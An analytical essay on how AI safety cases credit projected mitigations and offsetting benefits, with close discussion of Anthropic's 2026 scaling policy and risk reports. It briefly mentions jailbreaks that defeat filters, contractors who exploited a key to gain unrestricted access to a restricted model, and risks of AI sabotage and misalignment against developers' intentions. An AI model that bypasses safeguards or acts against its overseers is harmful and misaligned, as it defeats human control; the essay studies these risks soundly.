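# How far AI safety cases can rely on projected mitigations

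## What does it mean for a safety case to take credit for a mitigation?

A safety case is a reasoned argument in which a developer or operator uses evidence to show that its system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long written safety cases, and researchers and developers have recently begun to adapt them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A safety case normally informs a decision about whether to go ahead with something, such as a training run or the public release of a model.

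Most safety cases mention mitigations, which are measures that people expect to lower a risk, such as filters, access limits, monitoring and special training. A developer takes credit for a mitigation when it lets the mitigation's expected effect change the result of the safety case. For example, a developer might estimate the danger of releasing a model with no filter, judge that a filter would remove most of that danger, and enter the lower figure in the safety case. The credit is the difference between the two figures. A developer can also take credit by accepting a higher risk than it otherwise would because it expects the system to do some good elsewhere. In both cases the decision depends on an effect that somebody has to estimate, often before anyone has seen the mitigation at work.

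### Origins and structure

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift in regulation from checking compliance with rules to setting goals. The operator, who knows the plant better than the regulator, has to show how the plant meets those goals. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

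*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state how safe the system has to be. The arguments break that requirement into smaller claims and explain why the claims together satisfy it. The evidence supports the claims and includes test results and expert reports. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The developer has to overturn a presumption that the system is unsafe, so it cannot take credit for a safeguard merely because the safeguard is installed.

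Buhl and colleagues sketch a small example of a safety case for a language model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant monitors activity on the system and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The objective is to keep the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale, which researchers call an inability argument. The argument is divided into "red lines", each a specific dangerous capability. The evidence that the model crosses none of them comes from capability tests and from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope allows for some later improvement, such as a year of better prompting and tooling, and the developer has to prepare a new safety case once improvement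 exceeds that allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

In this example, the safety case describes the monitoring assistant but takes no credit for it, because the inability argument does not depend on it. If a test shows the model crossing one of the red lines, the inability argument fails, and the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards are effective. Buhl and colleagues expect this kind of argument for more capable systems. The monitoring assistant then becomes a premise of the case, and the release is acceptable only if the assistant detects enough of the misuse, staff act on its warnings in time, and suspended users cannot simply open another account. The developer now has to support each of these claims, which the inability argument did not require.

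Evidence alone does not justify taking credit for a mitigation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI safety case template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. For mitigations, that argument is often the difficult part. Suppose hired attackers get past a filter one time in ten. The claim that real attackers will also fail nine times in ten needs further reasons, for instance that real attackers have no more skill, time or patience than the hired ones.

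Feakins and colleagues also object that AI researchers tend to write safety cases only for the moment of deployment. In established practice, the case begins with development and continues until the operator retires the system. They give the example of aircraft engines, whose safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout the design, with tests as one step among many. A case written at the end risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found this problem in practice.

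Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them largely because the approach looks sensible. AI developers are adopting them anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star", while proposing that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

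### Risk before and after mitigation

Unmitigated risk is the risk a system would pose without the safeguards in question, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' safety frameworks as working in two stages. Developers first test whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, they apply mitigations, assess how effective those are, and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model that reaches the "High" capability level is deployed.

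Developers seldom observe either the unmitigated risk or the residual risk. They have good reason not to release a dangerous model without safeguards, so they estimate the unmitigated risk, and they usually calculate the residual risk by subtracting a credit for the safeguards from that estimate. An error in the estimate therefore carries over into the residual risk, however well the developer has tested its safeguards.

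Both figures also depend on what the developer compares the system with. Absolute risk is the level of risk itself, though Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term in its risk reports to mean the level of risk there would be if all developers had similar models and practices. Marginal risk is what one system adds to the risk that other developers' systems already impose. If several developers release similar models, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the absolute risk is large. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is supposed to be candid in its risk reports about models that pose absolute risk without adding much marginal risk.

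OpenAI applies a related idea earlier in the process, when it decides which dangerous capabilities to track and prepare for. One of its five criteria is that the risk should be "net new". This criterion does not measure how much risk a particular model adds.

Switching from absolute to marginal risk lowers the risk estimate, but it isn't a credit for a mitigation, because no safeguard has made anyone safer. A safety case that compares absolute risk before a mitigation with marginal risk after it would overstate the mitigation's effect, because part of the drop would come from the change of baseline.

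### Safeguards and offsetting benefits

A safety case can take credit for a safeguard, which lowers the risk the case addresses, or for an offsetting benefit, which is weighed against that risk without lowering it. A developer makes the second kind of argument when it claims that a model's contribution to medicine, cyber defence or safety research justifies some added danger. Developers' risk reports now contain both kinds of argument.

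On paper the two look alike. Write *r* for the risk before mitigation and *L* for the highest risk the developer will accept. With a safeguard that removes an amount *c* of risk, the safety case has to show that

*r* − *c* ≤ *L*.

With a benefit that the developer judges to be worth an amount *b* of extra risk, it has to show that

*r* ≤ *L* + *b*.

Moving *c* to the other side of the first line gives the two conditions the same form. But *c* stands for harm that does not happen, measured in the same units as *r*, and it protects the same people who were at risk. Adding *b* leaves the chance of catastrophe at *r*, even if the developer has estimated *b* exactly right.

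A safety case that relies on an offsetting benefit has to show that the benefit will occur and that it depends on taking the risk. If the developer could get the same research result from a model it keeps inside the company, the safety case can't count that result as a benefit of public release. The case also needs a way to convert benefits such as cures found or software flaws repaired into units of catastrophe risk, and it has to state who bears the risk and who receives the benefit.

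Habli and colleagues come closest to this last requirement. They place an ethics argument alongside the engineering arguments in a safety case to set out how trade-offs may be "justified, understood and accepted by affected stakeholders or their representatives", such as regulators. Their main concern is the opposite trade, in which a developer improves safety but does unjustified harm to fairness or human autonomy. But the requirement applies at least as strongly when the developer gives up safety.

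One of their own illustrations, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, makes a useful contrast. The patient who might be harmed by a wrong recommendation is also the patient who might be saved by a right one, and a doctor can weigh the two on that patient's behalf. Catastrophic risk from a widely available model does not divide up like this. It falls on people who have never used the model and were never asked, while much of the benefit goes to customers and to the developer, which also makes the judgement. A favourable total does not settle whether the people carrying the risk have reason to accept it. (With a safeguard the question hardly comes up, although one that moved the danger from one group to another would raise it again.)

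Some measures are hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations into five types: limiting what a model knows or can do, training it to behave well, detecting and interrupting misuse, controlling access, and supporting defences in the outside world. The last type includes monitoring wastewater for pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Developers may help with all of these, but whether the help lowers the risk in the safety case depends on the path from the model to the harm. Better DNA screening could stop an attack with a pathogen made from ordered DNA, so the developer can claim a reduction in that risk. It would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, so in a safety case about that risk, any credit for screening is an offsetting benefit and needs the longer argument.

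### Grades of support

The claim that a mitigation works can have very different kinds of support. Most cases fall into one of five grades, illustrated here with a filter on a model's answers.

| Grade | What stands behind the claim | Example | Projected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | A figure with no support of its own | The developer enters a round number to complete an estimate | Yes |
| Judged by experts | Estimates from people with relevant experience | Security specialists estimate the share of attempts the filter would stop | Yes |
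| Modelled | A calculation from several inputs | The developer combines estimates of attackers' numbers, skill and persistence | Yes |
| Tested in the laboratory | Measurements under controlled conditions | Red-teamers attack the filter and the developer counts their successes | Yes, as to its effect in use |
| Observed in use | Records from the deployed system | Logs and investigations show which real attempts the filter stopped | No, while conditions stay the same |

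The grades describe kinds of support, and a higher grade does not always mean greater accuracy. A careful expert estimate may be more accurate than a poor test. A model can look more rigorous than the judgements it contains, but if its most important input is an assumption, its output deserves about as much trust as that assumption.

Laboratory testing is the line in the table that is hard to classify. Its results can be impressive. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that held up against universal jailbreaks (methods of attack that defeat a model's protections across many requests) through thousands of hours of human red-teaming. But the safety case depends on the mitigation's effect on actual attackers, which laboratory results can support only by analogy. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports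 that Anthropic itself argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a dangerous question when a tester asks it once, but answer it after a user has spent an hour changing the context. So a mitigation supported only by laboratory results still counts as projected, though the projection has a firmer basis than a guess.

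For some mitigations, even laboratory tests provide little evidence. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the field lacks reliable methods to assess how effective it is to train models to behave well, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this training. Credit for such training will tend to rest on judgement, whereas a filter at least has a measurable error rate.

Observation in use has limits too. Logs show only the attempts that a developer noticed, and someone who gets past every safeguard may look like any other customer. Logs also record attempts, while a safety case about catastrophe depends on how many catastrophes the safeguard prevented. If catastrophes would be rare even without the safeguard, a year without one is very little evidence that the safeguard prevented any. An observed effect is also specific to the conditions in which it was observed, so a filter's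 effect becomes a projection again when the filter is used with a more capable model or against more determined attackers.

### A running example

The calculations below use an invented example. A developer plans to deploy a model that, without safeguards, would add a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. This is a marginal risk, since it is what the deployment adds, and a risk before mitigation. The catastrophe would result from misuse, and an "attempt" is one effort by a person or group to use the model to cause it.

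The developer has a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a monitor that reviews accounts and suspends those that appear to be preparing an attack. Each is projected to stop 90% of attempts, but the developer has observed neither in use. It wants credit for both as reductions in the same risk, and it claims no offsetting benefit.

Each 90% figure is for one safeguard working alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls together as well as separately, because controls that work alone can fail together. We can't tell from the two figures whether an attacker skilled enough to get past the filter would also know how to keep an account from looking suspicious.

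## How do AI developers use expected benefits to justify added risk?

Unlike the developer in the running example, Anthropic claims an offsetting benefit for its work, and it has written rules for making that claim. Broadly, it argues that the world gains from having a safety-minded company among the leading AI developers, and that this gain justifies the risk its models add. Anthropic makes this argument in the risk reports it began publishing in February 2026, under a policy it rewrote that month.

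### The rules in Anthropic's policy

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The changelog lists no changes to the provisions on benefits or marginal risk between the two versions.

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.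 Anthropic itself promises to maintain named protections, such as classifiers (automatic filters) and bug bounties. It expects to meet its own recommendation this way but does not guarantee that it will. For AI that can fully automate AI research, Anthropic writes that it cannot by itself make guarantees about the level of safety.

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after mitigation for each kind of threat, followed by an overall assessment. Anthropic then has to make a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether it believes corresponding benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

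The policy contains no method for making this determination. In the notation used earlier, the condition for relying on a benefit is *r* ≤ *L* + *b*, which means the risk may exceed the usual limit by no more than the benefit is worth. Anthropic only has to give its reasons. It does not have to quantify *L* or *b*, choose a unit for comparing them, or meet any particular standard of evidence for the benefit.

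Stricter rules apply to some uses of marginal risk. Anthropic has to do extra analysis if it concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. It then has to cover four matters:

- how its models and mitigations compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
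- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including any contribution to safety research and policy;
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

The requirement to report on advocacy is unusual. A developer that goes ahead because its rivals are doing so must show that it is also trying to change the conditions that make going ahead seem necessary.

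Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. They then share it with the company's Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

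Anthropic must provide the extra analysis when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the approval only when marginal risk plays a "major" role, a term the policy does not define. The officer's listed duties include making judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so an official whose decision would otherwise be final has a say in whether it needs approval. Read literally, the approval rule also covers only arguments from marginal risk, so the chief executive and the officer could by themselves approve a report which concluded that the risk was high in every sense but the benefits outweighed it.

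### The benefits argument of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It covers all of the company's activities, and Anthropic's most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its AI systems as "very low but not negligible" and gave the same rating to the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

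The report's sixth section turns to benefits. Anthropic does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but with the unstated steps supplied it runs roughly as follows:

1. The direct risks from Anthropic's models are low.
2. Anthropic can remain a leading developer only if it keeps developing and deploying highly capable models.
3. A leading developer can do useful things that others cannot do as well. It can direct AI towards fields such as the life sciences, make safety practices practical for a competitive company, and inform the public and policymakers with authority.
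4. Other developers copy the practices, and policymakers act on the information.
5. This lowers the risk of catastrophe or does enough good of other kinds to matter.
6. Anthropic's effect in speeding up other developers does not cancel the gain.
7. So Anthropic's continued development and deployment pass a "societal cost-benefit test".

Most of the report is devoted to supporting the claim that the direct risk is low, but that support is uneven. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its rating.

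Anthropic says much less about why it has to keep developing and deploying models. It writes that it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", but that losing it would mean losing an opportunity that is hard to replicate. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how much development the position requires. A company slightly behind the frontier might keep most of its influence, or a company at the frontier might keep it while releasing fewer models. The policy calls for a risk-benefit determination for each model in scope, though Anthropic may group similar models together. The February report makes a single determination for everything the company had done to date. An overall determination like this can be favourable even if some individual releases did more harm than good.

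Anthropic argues that safety work inside a leading company is valuable partly because it can make safety practices less burdensome, by revising tools and processes until a company can use them and still compete. For example, a filter that blocks every dangerous answer is of little use to a commercial developer if it also blocks a tenth of ordinary ones. A company with customers discovers such problems quickly, while an outside researcher would have to guess at many of them. Anthropic adds that policymakers are more likely to require a practice that a competitive company already follows.

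As evidence that its practices spread, Anthropic reports that several of its methods are widely used, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a set of written principles, and Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models' behaviour. It also notes that it was the first developer to adopt a responsible scaling policy. This evidence is relevant, but the report does not include how many developers adopted each method or what the method did for them. Anthropic points out that informing the world about AI can do good even if no other developer copies its practices.

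The section gives the least evidence for the claim that these activities lower the risk of catastrophe. Its only two figures are a 70 to 75% discount for nonprofit organisations and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who used certain research tools over 28 days, and neither measures a change in that risk. The table lists the benefits Anthropic claims, the evidence it cites, and the kind of evidence that would show an effect.

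| Benefit claimed | Evidence Anthropic cites | Evidence that would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices that others can copy | Wide use of its training and auditing methods | Fewer failures at a developer after it adopted a method |
| Protection against jailbreaks and theft | Publication of its own protective methods | Fewer successful attacks on developers that used them |
| Better policy | Advice on export controls; support for SB 53, a California law that passed | Signs that the support changed the outcome, and that the law changed developers' behaviour |
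| Public knowledge of risks | System cards and research on models with deliberately induced faults | A decision that a government or company made differently as a result |
| Useful applications | The nonprofit discount and the scientists' use of its tools | Results in health or science that would otherwise have come later |

Anthropic acknowledges that much of its technical safety research aims at scientific understanding and longer-term risks rather than immediate, tangible reductions in risk. Its progress reports follow the same pattern as the table. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two goals from its safety roadmap by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both may turn out to be valuable, but each goal was to start or finish a piece of work, not to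 achieve a measured change in risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are also not binding.

#### Acceleration of other developers

Anthropic also discusses a drawback that works against these benefits. Its work on powerful models may help other developers build them sooner, and those developers may have weaker safeguards. It describes three ways this could happen: competitors may distil its models (train their own models on its models' outputs), they may learn from leaked or inferred technical methods, and Anthropic's commercial success may draw more money and computing hardware into the industry.

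Faster AI progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But Anthropic suggests that speed may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It may also raise the chance that advanced AI comes from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And advanced AI might arrive before hardware becomes extremely plentiful, which would make a sudden further acceleration easier. The report does not weigh these arguments against each other or conclude that acceleration is harmful overall. It describes the issue as a caveat to its findings of low risk.

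Adding acceleration to the earlier condition makes the difficulty clearer. If *a* is the risk that Anthropic adds by speeding up others, the company has to show that

*r* + *a* ≤ *L* + *b*.

The February report argues that *r* is low, but it leaves open whether *a* is positive or negative and does not estimate the size of *b*. If *r* + *a* is already below *L*, the conclusion holds without the benefits. If *a* is large, the conclusion depends on *b*, and without a figure for *a* nobody can calculate how large *b* would have to be to break even. The determination includes the caveat about acceleration, but the executive summary states the same conclusion without it.

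Anthropic writes that the section on benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. By Anthropic's own account, little depended on the section in February, much as the safety case in Buhl and colleagues' example described a monitoring assistant but did not depend on it. Once the direct risks are no longer low, the list of activities changes from background to a premise of the argument, and each item needs the kind of evidence in the table's last column.

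### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions where the damage could be severe) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the rating for automated research as "low", held with less confidence than before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) treats that rating as unchanged, although the February report had it at "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap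 in the company's bioweapon classifiers.

The risks had risen a step, so the benefits had to outweigh slightly more risk. Anthropic again concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged this could change. All the risk ratings remained low, so they did not trigger the extra analysis of marginal risk.

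According to thezvi, Anthropic now explains more concretely how it accelerates AI development. It says that others are distilling its models, that other developers use Claude in their own AI research, and that its internal research spreads. Rud.is reports that Anthropic does not yet consider its defences against distillation highly robust. This matters for safety because a distilled copy may inherit the original's dangerous capabilities but none of its safeguards. Thezvi adds that rivals also push harder when they fall behind. He thinks Anthropic underplays this effect, which he sees clearly at OpenAI.

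The list of benefits grew too. In thezvi's summary it includes:

- delaying and restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities;
- refusing to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons;
- supporting state AI laws and opposing federal rules that would override them;
- maintaining robust safeguards;
- publishing information about its models and their risks;
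- research on alignment and on the character and welfare of its models.

Some of these items do not belong in *b*. When Anthropic holds back a dangerous model, it avoids a harm that exists only because it built the model. That restraint and the company's safeguards both lower *r*, and the residual risk in the report already reflects them. A safety case that lowers its risk estimate because of a safeguard and also lists that safeguard as a benefit counts it twice. Anthropic can still claim a separate benefit if its restraint persuades another developer to do the same, but it would need evidence about that developer.

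Thezvi broadly praises the report, but he gives the benefits "nonzero merit" and considers them well short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic. He sees both sides of the cost-benefit question and thinks a lot depends on how one expects the company to behave in future, because the point of reaching this position is to use it later. That makes *b* harder to check than most projections, since much of the benefit would come from decisions Anthropic has not yet had to make.

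### Release to defenders

A nearer-term version of the argument comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and decided that its capabilities were too advanced to release broadly in a responsible way. Instead, as *The Deferral Trap* describes, it gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead before similar capabilities reached less responsible actors. On 2 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI has likewise limited access to GPT-6 Astra.

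This claim involves far fewer steps between action and effect than the argument about staying at the frontier. A defender uses the model to find a flaw, the software's maker fixes it, and users install the fix. An attacker who later obtains a similar model then has one fewer flaw to find. Each step leaves records, so in principle a developer could measure most of the effect.

As with DNA screening, the repairs are a safeguard against some risks and an offset for others. If a safety case concerns cyberattacks with Mythos-class models, repairing the flaws those models would exploit lowers that risk. If it concerns the model itself acting outside human control, the repairs are mainly an offsetting benefit. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology urges policymakers to consider not only misuse but also what a highly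 capable model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. Limiting access to trustworthy organisations does little to address that second concern, because a trustworthy user can also give the model a difficult goal.

Published counts of the benefit are sparse. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, credited Mythos with finding hundreds of bugs in version 150 of the Firefox browser. He thought the model might finally give defenders a chance at complete victory over attackers. This is a more direct kind of evidence than anything in the February report's section on benefits. But it counts bugs found by one organisation, and the reduction in risk depends on more than that. If defenders repair *n* flaws early, attackers would otherwise have exploited a share *p* of them, and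 each exploited flaw would have caused an average harm *h*, then the benefit is

*n* × *p* × *h*.

Holley's figure bears on *n*, provided that Mozilla has repaired what it found. It provides no information about *p* or *h*. Many bugs in a browser only make it crash, while a few let an attacker take over the computer, and a count that mixes the two could be large while the benefit is small. (It could also be the other way round, since a single repaired flaw in very widely used software might prevent enormous damage.)

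The value of *p* depends heavily on timing. The project helps most if defenders have the model long before attackers have anything comparable. According to rud.is, models as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, already circulate freely. If so, the defenders' head start has largely ended, the restriction now mostly affects defenders left off the list, and releasing Mythos 5 generally would add little marginal risk. A developer that rejects rud.is' claim when defending its restrictions cannot then rely on it when estimating marginal risk.

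The head start also depends on the restrictions holding. According to thezvi, the August report describes a small number of contractors who found an exploit and obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. A safety case that relies on restricted release still needs estimates of both how often such unauthorized access happens and the flaws repaired.

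### Testing the argument from benefits

A benefit supports taking a risk only to the extent that it would not have occurred otherwise. Suppose the developer in the running example now claims an offsetting benefit. Its deployment adds a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year before mitigation, but the developer expects to publish research from the deployment that will help other developers lower the risk from their models by 2 in 1,000 a year. The claimed net effect is a reduction of 1 in 1,000. But if the other developers would have achieved three quarters of their reduction by themselves, the deployment accounts for a reduction of only 0.5 in 1,000, and its net effect is to increase risk by 0.5 in 1,000. If the developer could have done the research without deploying the model, the benefit of deployment is zero.

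Anthropic recognises the first of these problems. Its February report limits its claims to effects beyond those of the industry as a whole, which excludes the ordinary usefulness of AI that customers could get from a competitor. This limit is sensible, but some of the report's examples fit it better than others. Testing safety practices at the scale of a leading company's products fits well, because an outside group could not easily have done it. Discounts for charities fit less well, because any AI company could offer them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is in between, because the law might have passed without it.

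Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August, is relevant to the second problem. The company considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and plans to use it only internally. Thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal tasks or that releasing it might speed up competitors. Anthropic evidently expects to get research value from a model without releasing it, so it can't automatically count research as a benefit of the models it does release. It might reply that sales of the released models pay for the research. That is reasonable, but it would justify any sufficiently profitable release, so it provides little help in deciding which models to release.

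Developers have to make the same assumption about what rivals would do when they estimate a release's harms and its benefits. A release often adds little risk because other developers would otherwise supply a similar model, but they would also supply most of its ordinary benefits. A developer that assumes rivals would replace its model when it estimates the harms, but that nobody would when it estimates the benefits, will find almost any release worthwhile.

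#### Who receives the benefit

The benefits Anthropic claims go to different groups of people. If its safety practices lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, everyone exposed to that risk gains, including people who never use its products. This makes safety research a better offset than most, and because its benefit is itself a reduction in risk, there is no need to convert cures or discounts into units of risk. Research tools for scientists may eventually help many people, but the scientists and their patients benefit first, while the added risk falls on everyone.

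Glasswing's benefits are uneven. Repairing a flaw in a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. Organisations that run old or unusual software gain less, and in some industries they need help most. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions news of Iranian hackers breaking into American water and energy utilities. Glasswing began with selected technology companies, so it helps a water utility mainly through the utility's software suppliers. Platformer also reports that before the launch Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect such utilities, but according to techyes the agency did not appear to have access to the model at the time.

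#### Who judges

For decisions that do not depend on marginal risk, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the judgement. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic would reach a favourable conclusion and adds, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." Both officials work for a company whose revenue and standing depend on the answer. Bias could distort the benefit estimate, *b*, more than the risk estimate, because nothing yet constrains *b* in the way that capability tests and red-team results constrain the risk estimate.

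The policy requires Anthropic to obtain an external review when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time. External reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they must state whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, which could include the risk-benefit determination. As of August, neither route had led to a review, because the Trust had not requested one, according to thezvi, and Anthropic did not consider its models to have crossed the threshold. A separate yearly third-party review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

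None of these arrangements gives the people who bear the risk a say, which Habli and colleagues' ethics argument would require. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Marginal risk or absolute limits

Anthropic says it moved away from an absolute limit because developers face a collective action problem. The total risk to the world depends on several developers, so none of them can secure the result they all want by acting alone. If a careful developer stopped until its models met a strict standard while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose its access to frontier models and its influence on policy, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic adds that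 this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is sound on its assumptions. A limit that only one company observes does have a real defect, because it caps that company's contribution to the risk without capping the total. But every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose four developers offer equally capable models that together create a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100 a year. If any one developer withdraws, attackers can use the other three, and the risk stays close to 1 in 100. Each developer can therefore correctly calculate that its own marginal risk is near zero, even though the risk would fall by the full 1 in 100 if all four withdrew together.

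The comparison also shifts over time. When one developer releases a more capable model and its rivals catch up, their models become part of the baseline for the developer's next release. That release then appears to add less risk, partly because the earlier one helped rivals catch up. Under an absolute limit, a competitor's progress would not change how much risk a developer may add.

Anthropic's main reply is that it still acknowledges the absolute standard. The policy requires the company to be candid about absolute risk, and its recommendations for the industry describe what an adequate standard would require. Anthropic has also campaigned for rules that would bind its competitors. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test for specified risks and publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and it argued that transparency alone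 would not be enough. Disclosure and advocacy make it more likely that someone will eventually solve the collective problem, but they do not reduce the risk that people bear in the meantime.

The policy also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations where the collective-action argument no longer holds. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs. These commitments follow from the argument, since a developer with no close rival can't blame competition for the risk.

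But these two commitments place the burden of proof on the case for stopping, whereas a traditional safety case places it on the case for proceeding. Anthropic notes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and neither commitment takes effect when the evidence about competitors is unclear. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

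Supporters of absolute limits also value them because developers set them in advance. Thezvi recalls that such policies were originally meant to be if-then commitments, in which the developer takes an agreed step if a model reaches a certain capability. The commitment matters most when a release is imminent and the developer has every incentive to decide that the step is unnecessary. In his earlier commentary, he argues that the standard under the new policy is a "strong argument" and that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so he concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust.

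Thezvi also acknowledges that if developers can never relax their rules, they will avoid writing strict ones, because their early guesses about which capabilities are dangerous will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic, for example, revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Thezvi thinks developers should be able to loosen a rule on good evidence, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, particularly when the change responds to a pending release.

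Much of the dispute depends on how competitors would react if a leading developer stopped. If they continued at the same speed, the developer would achieve little by stopping and would lose its influence. If some of them slowed down, or if a prominent pause led governments to act, stopping could considerably lower the total risk. Anthropic's policy treats the first outcome as likely enough to plan for, but cites no measurement of how rivals respond. The collective-action argument also applies only to a developer acting alone, so it is not a reason to oppose an absolute limit that binds every developer at once.

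## How is the effect of a mitigation projected?

A developer has to estimate how much its safeguards reduce risk before it can compare its remaining risk with an absolute limit or with the risk from its rivals' models. Researchers usually split the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimate each step separately, and multiply the estimates.

### The residual-risk formula

For misuse, the simplest version has four inputs:

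- *N*, the number of attempts in a year;
- *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds without the safeguard;
- *s*, the share of those successes that the safeguard prevents;
- *H*, the average harm from a success.

The risk that remains is

residual risk = *N* × *q* × (1 − *s*) × *H*.

The result is an expected harm per year, such as deaths or dollars. A safety case about the probability of a catastrophe, as in the running example, leaves out *H*. The 1 in 1,000 a year in that example might come from ten attempts a year that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, or from one attempt a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The formula gives the same result for both, although a developer can learn something from ten attempts a year and very little from one.

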